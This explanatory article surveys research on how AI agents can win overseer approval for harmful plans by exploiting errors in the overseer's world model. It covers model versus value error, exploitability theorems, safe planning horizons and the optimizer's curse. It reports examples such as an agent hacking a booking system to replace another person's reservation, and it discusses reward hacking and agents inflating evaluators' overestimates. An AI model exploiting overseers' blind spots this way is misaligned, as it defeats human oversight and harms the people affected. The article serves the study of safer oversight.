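# How an AI agent can exploit errors in its overseer's world model

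## Two ways an overseer's approval can be wrong

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal, such as booking a table, rewriting a company's software or moving stock around a warehouse. Developers and users usually put an overseer in place, which is a person, a group or another AI system that judges the agent's actions and rewards, approves or blocks them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several forms of oversight, including checkpoints where the agent must stop for approval, monitoring while it works, review of actions in batches, and review with the help of other AI systems. Agents now take so many actions in a row that people cannot approve every one.

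An overseer's approval of an action depends on what they value and what they think the action will cause, and an error in either can make the approval wrong. An overseer who has sound values and expresses them clearly will still approve a harmful action if they do not foresee the harm. Failing to foresee harm matters more as agents get better at searching for actions that win approval, because the overseer will not count that harm against an action.

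The usual vocabulary for these problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an environment that is always in some state. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward (a number) scores what happened. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. The true dynamics are the real world's actual transition probabilities. Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 arriving after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead consequences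 count: 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

A world model is a representation, in a mind or a machine, that predicts what follows from an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) traces the idea to cognitive science and the theory of mental models, the theory that people reason about the world through simplified internal versions of it. Engineers now train neural networks to serve as world models. Overseers have world models too, though few write them down. An example is a water engineer's sense of how fast a river rises after heavy rain.

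### Model error and value error

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) writes the value of a policy in a form that keeps forecasts and values apart. Let N(s, a; π, T) be the number of times that policy π is expected to take action a in state s if the transition model is T, with later visits discounted. Then the value of the policy is

J(π; T, R) = Σ N(s, a; π, T) × R(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The transition model T enters only through the counts, and the reward function R only through the scores.

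Let T be the true dynamics and R what the overseer would want on reflection. The overseer has neither. They have a world model T̂ and a scoring R̂, and their approval is J(π; T̂, R̂), the expected value of their scoring under their model. The gap between approval and true value then splits in two:

approval − true value = [J(π; T̂, R) − J(π; T, R)] + [J(π; T̂, R̂) − J(π; T̂, R)].

The left bracket is the share due to model error, where the overseer has the right values but forecasts outcomes wrongly. The right bracket is the share due to value error, where the overseer scores outcomes wrongly.

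An overseer must choose between two plans for running a reservoir. Plan A gains 4 and has a 0.1% risk of a flood. Plan B gains 5 and has a 10% risk. A flood causes a loss of 100, so plan A is worth 4 − 0.001 × 100 = 3.9 and plan B is worth 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.

A misinformed overseer correctly counts a flood as a loss of 100 but believes plan B's flood risk is only 0.1%. A callous overseer knows the risk is 10% but counts a flood as a loss of only 1. Both score plan B at 4.9 and choose it.

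| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 3.9 | −5 |
| Misinformed overseer | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Callous overseer | 3.999 | 4.9 |
| Overseer with both faults | 3.999 | 4.999 |

When the overseer has both faults, the split between model error and value error depends on which is corrected first. If the scoring is corrected first, as in the formula above, model error accounts for 9.9 of the gap on plan B and value error for 0.099. Correcting the beliefs first swaps the two figures. Correcting either fault alone leaves B ahead of A, so a reform that fixes only the overseer's information, or only their priorities, will seem to have achieved nothing.

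### What approval scores cannot reveal

Someone who sees only the score of 4.9 cannot tell which fault produced it. Seeing the scores of other plans may not help. The misinformed and callous overseers do score Plan A slightly differently, at 3.9 and 3.999. But an overseer who underestimates every flood risk by a factor of a hundred gives every plan exactly the same score as the callous overseer, because a hundredth of the risk times the full harm equals the full risk times a hundredth of the harm.

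Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limits. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because a planner that pursues a reward function and one that works against the negated function produce the same behaviour and are about equally complex. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already made the milder point that a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences if the person may hold false beliefs.

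So an observer needs assumptions, though perhaps fairly modest ones. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) simulated two people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believes that the robot can pass through a wall and emerge on the opposite side, so the two choose differently between short stretches of movement. By assuming that each choice reflects the reward collected along the way plus the chooser's own estimate of what will follow, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward function from both people, using roughly 15,000 choices. The simulated people did choose by that rule, but real overseers may not. Learning was faster when both stretches ended in the same place, because the estimates of what follows then cancel and the choice depends only on the reward collected along the way.

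### Showing the overseer the outcomes

A more direct test, which requires no forecast, is to show the overseer the true distribution of outcomes and see whether they withdraw approval. When the misinformed overseer learns that plan B floods the valley in 10 cases out of 100, they rescore it at −5 and switch to A. The callous overseer already knew this and stays with B. Withdrawing approval therefore indicates a model error, while continuing to approve a harmful plan indicates a value error. An overseer who continues to approve may also have had false beliefs, since one with both faults stays with B too.

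Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes a user who asks an agent for a reservation at a fully booked restaurant. The agent hacks the booking system and replaces an existing reservation with one in the user's name. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up, but would withdraw that approval if they learned of the hack.

Nobody knows the true distribution of outcomes for an important decision, so in practice the test needs a substitute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a related standard, informed oversight, under which the overseer knows everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and correctly endorses that output. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators simulated outcomes before they give feedback, so that they no longer have to predict them. But the simulated outcomes come from another world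 model, which has its own errors. A single real outcome can also mislead. Plan B produces no flood nine times in ten, and a misinformed overseer who saw one such result would count a gain of 5 and approve the plan again.

### Forecasts inside the scoring

The test works cleanly when the overseer's scoring applies only to outcomes and their forecasts are separate, but real scoring rules mix the two. Marklund and Van Roy point out that in chess, a person who only wants to win may often favour lines of play that capture the opponent's queen. A bonus for taking the queen looks like a value, but it is really a prediction that taking her makes winning more likely.

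The standard formalism allows the same mixing. *Reinforcement Learning* calculates the reward for an action in a given state by averaging over the possible next states, so an action's score already contains a forecast. An overseer who scores one action at a time can therefore still be affected by model error, even though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that a policy's value no longer depends on the transition model when γ = 0. In the reservoir case, an overseer who assigns 4.9 directly to adopting plan B still believes that the flood risk is 0.1%, but that false belief is now in R̂ instead of T̂.

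*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe end state but mixes up the switches that lead to the safe and unsafe states. The supervisor therefore writes a reward that sends the robot to the unsafe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that no reward function could both look right to this supervisor and bring the robot to safety. That seems to depend on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch, as their example requires because the robot can't act after reaching an end state. If the robot were rewarded for being in the safe state and had a correct model, it would press the correct switch, whatever the supervisor believed about the wiring.

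Even an accurate forecast does damage when the scoring treats it as a value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state worth −1, and then a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state for a long wait. Suppose the scoring credits the intermediate state with a twentieth of the goal's reward because that state leads to the goal. If the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough, the agent scores best by staying in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst policy by the person's real values.

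The belief behind that credit was true, since the intermediate state does lead to the goal. If the person sees what the agent is doing, they withdraw approval immediately, which counts as a model error under the test. But the written scoring rule still gives the same outcomes top marks, which counts as a value error. So when a rule has forecasts built into it, the type of error depends on whether one tests the person or the rule.

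A person's model error can also become a value error in a system that learns from them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations of a person who, much like the misinformed overseer, has the right reward but believes that unintended moves are rarer than they are. A learner that assumed this person's beliefs were accurate inferred the wrong reward.

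### False beliefs about the present and about the future

The misinformed overseer could have arrived at 0.1% in two ways. They might not know that a spillway gate has jammed. This is an error about the present state, and the jammed gate is a latent variable, a fact that the overseer cannot observe directly and has to infer. Or they might know about the gate but underestimate how quickly water will rise behind it, which is an error about what an action will cause. Formally, the overseer has a probability distribution over possible current states of the world and a transition model that predicts how each state will change, and either can be wrong.

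*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example of an overseer who is wrong about the present state. A warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the rack is hazardous. The retrieval is worth +430 to her if the rack is sound and −840 if it is hazardous, so she expects a value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and allows it. In fact, a bracket has partly collapsed, so the true value is −840. The operator is missing only this fact, which the robot's sensors have registered. Her values are correct, she is right about what would follow from each condition of the rack, and 30% is a fair estimate given her evidence.

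Dragan's restaurant reservation is another example, because the hack is over by the time the user judges the result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) measures such cases by their overestimation error, the amount by which an evaluator overrates what happened after seeing only part of it. Training on that evaluator's feedback gives the agent an incentive to increase the error.

Mathematically, the border between the two kinds of false belief is partly a matter of convention, because one can treat an unknown feature of the dynamics, such as how fast this particular valley drains, as another hidden fact about the present. The distinction is still useful in practice because an inspector can look at a gate this afternoon, and an agent that has detected the fault can report it, while nobody can inspect a flood that has not happened.

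### Honest mistakes and exploitation

Every overseer misjudges some actions, and how much this matters depends on how the actions they review are selected. Suppose an overseer receives a hundred reservoir plans, ninety-nine like A and one like B, and misjudges only B. If an engineer picks one of the hundred at random, the average true value is 3.81, and the overseer approves a bad plan one time in a hundred. If an agent submits the plan that the overseer will score highest, it submits B every time, and the true value is −5. The overseer has the same beliefs in both cases, and the overseer's scores are off by an average of only 0.1 across the hundred plans.

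The agent's choice of B is model exploitation, in which optimizing under an imperfect world model leads it to prefer a policy that is worse under the true dynamics. The equivalent problem with values is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score from a reward that departs from what its designer intended. Neither requires malice, and the agent need not even represent the overseer's mistake. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that the danger can come from an outside adversary or "endogenously from the optimizer itself". Dragan similarly distinguishes accidents, in which a system with power over important decisions causes harm without aiming at anything harmful, from "optimized misalignment", in which it competently pursues a goal that is not quite what people want.

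The two differ in whether the agent would have proposed the same action to an overseer who judged it correctly. The agent would not have proposed plan B to such an overseer, because it would have submitted A if B had scored −5. In Tong's warehouse, the robot would have proposed the same retrieval, because a fixed policy generates its proposals and takes no account of the bracket or of what the operator believes. Her mistake is therefore an honest one on this definition, even though the robot's sensor data contains the fact she was missing. If that policy is trained on her approvals, though, it will learn to favour retrievals that look safe from the warehouse floor, whether or not the rack is sound.

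## When an imperfect model ranks policies wrongly

An overseer choosing between two plans only needs to know which one is better. In the reservoir case, an overseer who undervalued both plans by 50 would still choose plan A. The misinformed overseer chose plan B because their false belief about floods made it look better than plan A.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition of exploitation on reversals like this one. Fix the rewards and the set of policies that the agent could follow. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

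J(π; T) > J(π′; T) and J(π′; T′) > J(π; T′).

If T is the true dynamics and T′ is the overseer's world model, then π is actually better, but the overseer would choose π′. Both inequalities use the same rewards, so the overseer's values are correct and only their forecasts can cause the reversal. The definition depends on the order of the policies, not on how far apart their values are.

By this standard, an error that affects every option equally does no harm. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) makes this point about learned world models, which use much of their capacity to predict things that no available action would change, such as weather and background motion. Some engineers already judge world models by how well they rank policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on testing robot policies inside a learned model, uses as its central measure how closely simulated results match real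 ones, including in the ranking of policies.

### Why nearly every imperfect model reverses some pair

A world model causes no reversals if it puts every pair of policies in the right order. The paper calls such a model equivalent to the true dynamics. A model that gives every policy the same value also causes no reversals, and the paper calls it trivial. The main theorem is that, when the set of policies is rich enough, every other model reverses at least one pair.

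The argument treats a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. Suppose a reservoir operator opens a gate early with probability x after heavy rain and with probability y after light rain. Each pair (x, y) is a policy, like a point on a map where height represents the policy's value. The true dynamics and the overseer's world model produce different landscapes. The gradient at a point is how fast the height changes as x or y increases.

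Suppose that at some point the true gradient is (3, 1) and the overseer's is (1, 3). The overseer is right that opening the gate early more often would help in both kinds of weather, but wrong about which kind it would help more in. If the agent lowers x by 0.01 and raises y by 0.01, the overseer's score rises by 0.02 and the true value falls by 0.02, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair. A step like this exists wherever both gradients are nonzero and point in different directions.

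The only way to avoid a wrong ranking is for the gradients of the true value and the overseer's score to point the same way throughout the region. The paper proves that the two models then put all policies in the same order. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the gradients line up in a small region, they line up everywhere. Policies with equal true value also form a connected set, so any one of them can be changed gradually into any other without changing the true value. Because the gradients line up, the overseer's score stays constant along the way too. The score therefore depends only on the true value and rises with it.

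"Rich enough" means that the set contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in its action probabilities. Many restricted sets still qualify, including the set of all policies within some fixed amount of the best achievable value, and the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take one action with a probability of at least, say, 0.99. An overseer therefore can't rule out reversals by considering only good policies or only predictable ones.

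The result for near-optimal policies is less alarming if "near-optimal" refers to true value. If every policy in the set is within 0.1 of the true best, a reversal within the set can reduce the true value of the chosen policy by at most 0.1. But an overseer who doesn't know the true dynamics can only identify policies that are near-optimal under their own model, and the true values of those policies may differ by any amount.

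### Rewriting a false forecast as a false reward

The definition copies one for reward functions from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward function that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the true order, although it creates some ties. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

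Skalse and colleagues proved a similar inevitability theorem for rewards, but their proof does not carry over to world models because it relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards. Doubling the reward for visiting a state doubles what those visits contribute to the policy's value. The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one of them changes how often the agent reaches every later state. The gradient argument avoids this problem by comparing two value functions regardless of why they differ, so it also covers hacking.

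One can also rewrite any single case of exploitation as a case of hacking. Suppose π is truly better but the overseer's model ranks π′ higher. One can keep the true dynamics and define a reward R′ that equals, for each action in each state, the expected number of visits under π′ minus the expected number under π. With this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences, which is always positive. A person with perfect forecasts and the reward R′ would therefore also choose π′, like the mistaken overseer.

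In the reservoir case, without discounting, R′ assigns 1 to adopting plan B and −1 to adopting plan A. It also assigns 0.099 to a flood and −0.099 to a dry valley, where 0.099 is the difference between plan B's 10% flood rate and plan A's 0.1%. Plan B's expected reward is therefore higher by about 2.02. Nobody at the reservoir wants floods, so R′ doesn't describe what the overseer wants. It reproduces the overseer's choice between these two plans, but it might rank a third plan differently than the overseer would.

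The rewriting does not work in the other direction. A false reward can reverse the ranking of any two policies that a false forecast can reverse, but it can also reverse some rankings that no false forecast can. Suppose R gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes action a, and R′ gives 1 whenever it takes action b, whatever the state. "Always a" is better under R and "always b" is better under R′, so the two rewards are hackable. But no false belief about the dynamics could lead someone with reward R to choose "always b" over "always a", because "always a" gets a reward of 1 at every step, whichever states follow.

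### When the agent has only a few options

An overseer who picks from a short list seems better placed, because the theorem depends on being able to adjust policies slightly. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies and any true reward, some other reward ties some policies that the true reward ranks differently, without reversing any ranking or making all the policies equal. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite and stops at the first tie, since a pair must tie before it can reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, since otherwise every pair would tie at once.

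No such guarantee holds for world models. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 in both states, another earns 0 in both, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Their order is the same under every possible transition model, so there is no imperfect model that orders them differently, let alone one that does so without reversing any pair.

The counterexample is weaker evidence of danger than the paper's remark that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" suggests. Any overseer would rank its three policies correctly, so nothing goes wrong. It does rule out a general guarantee, and the paper leaves open what conditions would restore one. For rewards, the guarantee is only that some safe imperfect reward exists, so the one in use may still be hackable. For example, the cleaning robot has only eight policies, yet a reward that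 counts only the attic is hackable.

A clear winner protects an overseer who is choosing from a short list of options. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if the best option beats the runner-up by more than twice the largest error in any option's estimated value, the option with the highest estimate is the best one.

An overseer that ranks a short list of plans correctly can still choose wrongly once the agent is allowed to randomize between them. Suppose three plans are truly worth 0, 4 and 10, and the overseer values them at 0, 6 and 10, which puts them in the right order. The agent offers to toss a fair coin between the best plan and the worst. The toss is worth 5 on average, under both the true values and the overseer's. That beats the middle plan's true value of 4, but the overseer values the middle plan at 6 and rejects the toss.

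### How forecasting errors accumulate

The paper uses the simulation lemma to bound the size of a reversal, which the inevitability theorem does not quantify. The lemma limits how far a policy's value under a world model can be from its true value. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, which is about how an agent can learn an unknown environment efficiently. Lobel and Parr (2024) derived the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

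Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. If a pump never breaks and the overseer thinks it has a 1% chance of breaking each day, that error is 0.01. After one step, the true probability distribution over the agent's states and the one the model predicts overlap by at least 1 − δ. Each further step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed overlap falls to half after 69 steps.

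If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two forecasts of the reward at step t can differ by at most the part that does not overlap. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives, with h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ),

|J(π; T) − J(π; T′)| ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

B denotes the right-hand side. The classic version of the lemma has γh²δ instead, because it adds an error of δ at every step, even after the two forecasts have nothing in common. With h = 100 and δ = 0.02, the tight bound B is 66 and the classic bound is 198, although no policy can earn more than 100.

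The pump example shows that the tight bound can be exact. Suppose the pump earns 1 a day while it works and nothing once it has broken, and the effective horizon is 11 days. Its true value is 11. The overseer expects a 1% daily chance of failure and values it at 10, so the error is 1, which equals B.

### The safe horizon

To separate serious reversals from negligible ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes its definition. Two models are ε-exploitable if π is truly better than π′ by more than ε and the overseer's model puts π′ ahead of π by more than ε. Adding the two margins gives more than 2ε. That sum also equals the overseer's underestimate of π plus their overestimate of π′, and neither can exceed B. So a reversal of this size requires B > ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon,

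H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the effective horizon is at most H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. With ε = 1, the formula for H reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so a model error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. The paper also gives a simpler and slightly more cautious rule, which is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

| Model error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Square-root rule, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 0.1 | Square-root rule, ε = 0.1 |
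|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 100 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

A model has to become a hundred times more accurate to support a horizon roughly ten times as long, partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the maximum possible value grows with the horizon. If the overseer instead tolerates errors of up to 10% of that maximum, the model supports a horizon of about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 steps at δ = 0.0001.

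No better formula is possible without further assumptions. Suppose that one maintenance routine keeps the pump running forever, another leaves it with a 1% daily chance of failure, and the overseer mistakes each for the other. At a horizon of 11 days, the first routine is worth 11 and the second 10, but the overseer values the first at 10 and the second at 11. Both margins are exactly 1, and both are greater than 1 at any longer horizon.

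The definition of "safe" only counts reversals in which the overseer's own preference is strong, but an agent that maximizes the overseer's score will also act on a weak preference. Suppose the overseer thinks the good routine carries a 1% daily risk and the bad routine very slightly less, when the bad routine's true risk is 2%. At a horizon of 11 days, the overseer values both at about 10, with the bad routine slightly higher. The true values are 11 for the good routine and 9.17 for the bad one, so the overseer loses 1.83 even though the horizon is safe for a tolerance of 1. Lobel and Parr's bound does apply here, so the policy that is best under the model falls short of the true best by at most 2B.

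If the rewards do not run from 0 to 1, the tolerance must also be scaled by their range. At the reservoir, rewards run from −100 for a flood to 5 for plan B's gain, so a tolerance of 1 in the formula corresponds to 105. The misinformed overseer's mistake, which lost 8.9 in reward, would fall well within that tolerance and count as negligible. Where one outcome is catastrophic, only a very small ε gives a useful guarantee, and a smaller ε shortens the safe horizon.

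### What a shorter horizon costs

Experiments with learned models support the advice to plan less far ahead when the model is poor. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from a few short trajectories, and planned with different discount factors. They scored all the resulting policies with a discount factor of 0.99. Planning with a lower one could give better policies, and the best discount factor for planning rose as they added data.

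Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting how many policies could be optimal under some transition model, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is usually just one. As γ approaches 1, there are at least 256 in a problem with 1,024 deterministic policies. When fewer policies could be optimal, a modelling error has fewer chances to rank a bad one first. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that plans inside a learned model. On four control tasks, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% below its level at the system's usual horizon of 6.

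But a short horizon can hide a problem without solving it. The safe-horizon theorem applies the same discount factor to the true value and the overseer's estimate, so with an effective horizon of 11, a flood 50 steps away hardly counts in either. Jiang and colleagues' bound includes a separate term for what the planner ignores. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this term equals the horizon that matters minus the planning horizon. If consequences matter over 100 steps and the overseer looks 11 ahead, this term alone allows a loss of 89 out of a possible 100. Developers who deliberately train an agent to be short-sighted face the same trade-off.

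### How much this says about a real overseer

The theorem guarantees that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that the error is large or that an agent will find it. The paper's small examples suggest that δ is a poor guide to how badly a particular overseer will go wrong. At an effective horizon of 10, one pair of models with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66 (tight bound 8.79), while another with δ = 0.64 had one of 4.35 (tight bound 8.52). A model with δ = 0.14 caused no reversals among the policies compared.

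Skalse and colleagues give the same warning about rewards, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts reversals that nobody needs to worry about, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change but earns no reward for it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses an alternative definition that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It applies to a mistaken reward that tracks the true one under some reference policy, and it counts as hacking only cases where the best policy under the mistaken reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. A version for forecasts would test whether the overseer ends up worse off than if they had never used the agent. That seems closer to what an overseer needs to know, and plan B would fail this test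 if the overseer had been running plan A before.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, trained 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, a running "cheetah" and a walking figure, and ranked them with a learned world model. The model put about 2% of cheetah policy pairs and 10% of walker policy pairs in the wrong order. Its errors partly cancelled, as expected when it is wrong about two policies in the same way.

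Ariq and Ahmad also optimized ten policies per task against the fixed world model. The true return fell by an average of 22 for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, while the predicted return fell by 5 and 17. The model therefore understated the decline, but optimization didn't, on average, produce policies with higher predicted returns than before. Planners in other settings do find errors that make a plan look better than it is, so this result doesn't show that optimizing against a world model is generally safe.

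Choosing between single actions may be harder than ranking whole policies. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested learned models that screen a robot's proposed movements for safety. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen unsafe case as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across different situations, the models scored between 0.78 and 0.86. When comparing 16 candidate actions within one situation, five of them scored only 0.55 to 0.56. A model given the situation but not the action did as well as any of them on the test across situations, which suggests that they had mostly learned which situations are dangerous. An overseer could likewise recognize dangerous situations but be poor at judging which of the agent's proposed actions is safer.

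The safe horizon is also hard to apply to a person, because nobody can measure δ for human beliefs. People don't hold a probability for every next state after every action. Because δ is the worst case over all states and actions, an overseer who is completely wrong about one obscure state and right about everything else has δ = 1. With ε = 1, their safe horizon is 2 steps, even if no sensible policy ever visits that state. Using the average error instead would lose the guarantee, since an agent's policy might lead straight to the states that the overseer misjudges most.

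For learned world models, disagreement between several models trained on the same data is a warning sign. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) write in *RENEW* that exploitation is "essentially unavoidable" for imperfect models but in practice concentrates where the model is uncertain. Their method finds those places and asks people which of two imagined sequences is more physically realistic. It doesn't ask which is more successful, because people might then favour a shortcut through a wall. In tests where a computer supplied the answers, 1,600 comparisons raised a model's accuracy in ten-by-ten mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons started from randomly chosen places. A human overseer may give no such sign, as when the misinformed overseer at the reservoir had no doubt about the 0.1%.

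The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and that everyone can see the current state. Kearns and Singh noted in 2002 that the second assumption may be impractical, and it fails for an overseer who does not know that a spillway gate has jammed. One can treat the overseer's beliefs as the state instead, but beliefs vary continuously, and the proofs don't cover that case. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) finds support for the idea that shorter planning horizons help especially when part of the state is hidden, but this practical finding does not replace the guarantee.

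*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the simulation lemma for continuous states, in environments where each action has only one possible result. This version requires that small differences between states do not grow too quickly as the agent acts. Many physical systems meet that condition most of the time, but a reservoir does not when the water is near the top of the dam, because a centimetre of water can then determine whether the valley floods.

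## How search finds the errors in a learned model

An agent that compares many plans tends to find the ones that an imperfect world model overrates, because it keeps the plan with the highest predicted value. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the agent can't tell which from the score alone. The agent doesn't need to know about the error or intend to deceive anyone for this to happen.

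### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the basic effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the recommended option tends to be worth less than its estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option it belongs to. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, that second estimate equals the best option's true value, and no option is worth more. If errors ever affect the choice, the highest estimate is, on average, higher than the chosen option's true value.

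The gap grows with the number of options. Suppose that every option is truly worth 0 and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If F(v) is the probability that a single estimate is at most v, and f is its density, then the highest of n estimates averages

∫ v × n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v) dv.

This comes to 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million.

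The gap is smaller when the options differ in true value, because errors then affect the choice less often. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported an average overestimate of 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader found a mistake in their simulation.

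If all the options are worth the same, the analyst is disappointed but would have done no better with another choice. Search causes harm when some options are both harmful and overrated. Suppose that one reservoir plan in 1,000 is like plan B, which the misinformed overseer scores at 4.9 but is worth −5, and that the rest are like plan A, worth 3.9. An agent drafts plans at random and submits the one that the overseer will score highest. The chance that it submits a plan like B is about 1% with 10 drafts, 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000, and 99% with 5,000.

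### Correlated errors and shrinkage

Errors that affect all options alike do less harm. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is 0.5 too high on average. This average overestimate falls to 0 if the two errors are always the same and rises to 1 if they are always opposite, because one estimate is then always too high. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair has correlation ρ, the average overestimate is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

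An overseer who misjudges how much water the reservoir holds may still rank the plans correctly. But underestimating flood risk makes every risky plan look better than every cautious one. The errors on risky plans are correlated, so a search can find a region of overrated plans.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat estimates as noisy and pull them towards what one would have expected beforehand, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose that true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that an estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ. The revised estimate is

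m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If every estimate is equally noisy, this lowers the high scores without changing their order. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine each hold 45, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. Someone who expects boxes to hold about 45 coins, give or take 5, revises the 60 to 49 and correctly takes the box with 50, but someone who expects 45, give or take 10, revises it to 54 and takes the wrong box.

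The correction works only if the prior expectations are about right, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker should get them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that Bayesian estimates are arguably most sensitive to the prior when they describe a winner selected from many candidates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate the chosen option's value accurately or to minimize the loss from choosing badly.

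An overseer with the right prior could use shrinkage without knowing how many plans the agent had considered. But the prior and the error size σ must describe the plans that the agent searches through, and an overseer's experience comes from plans that people usually propose. An overseer who feels certain of their forecast also sets σ close to 0 and so barely revises it.

### When a longer search makes the plan worse

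Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens to a plan as a search continues. They compare bad plans to adversarial examples, such as a pattern of coloured blocks optimized until an image classifier labels it a cat.

Their experiments used latent world models, which turn each camera image into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers change after an action. The planner is given an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is close to it. The main planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds it returns the average of its final distribution as the plan. After every round, Tian and colleagues also ran the current plan in the task's simulator, which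 counts as the true dynamics here.

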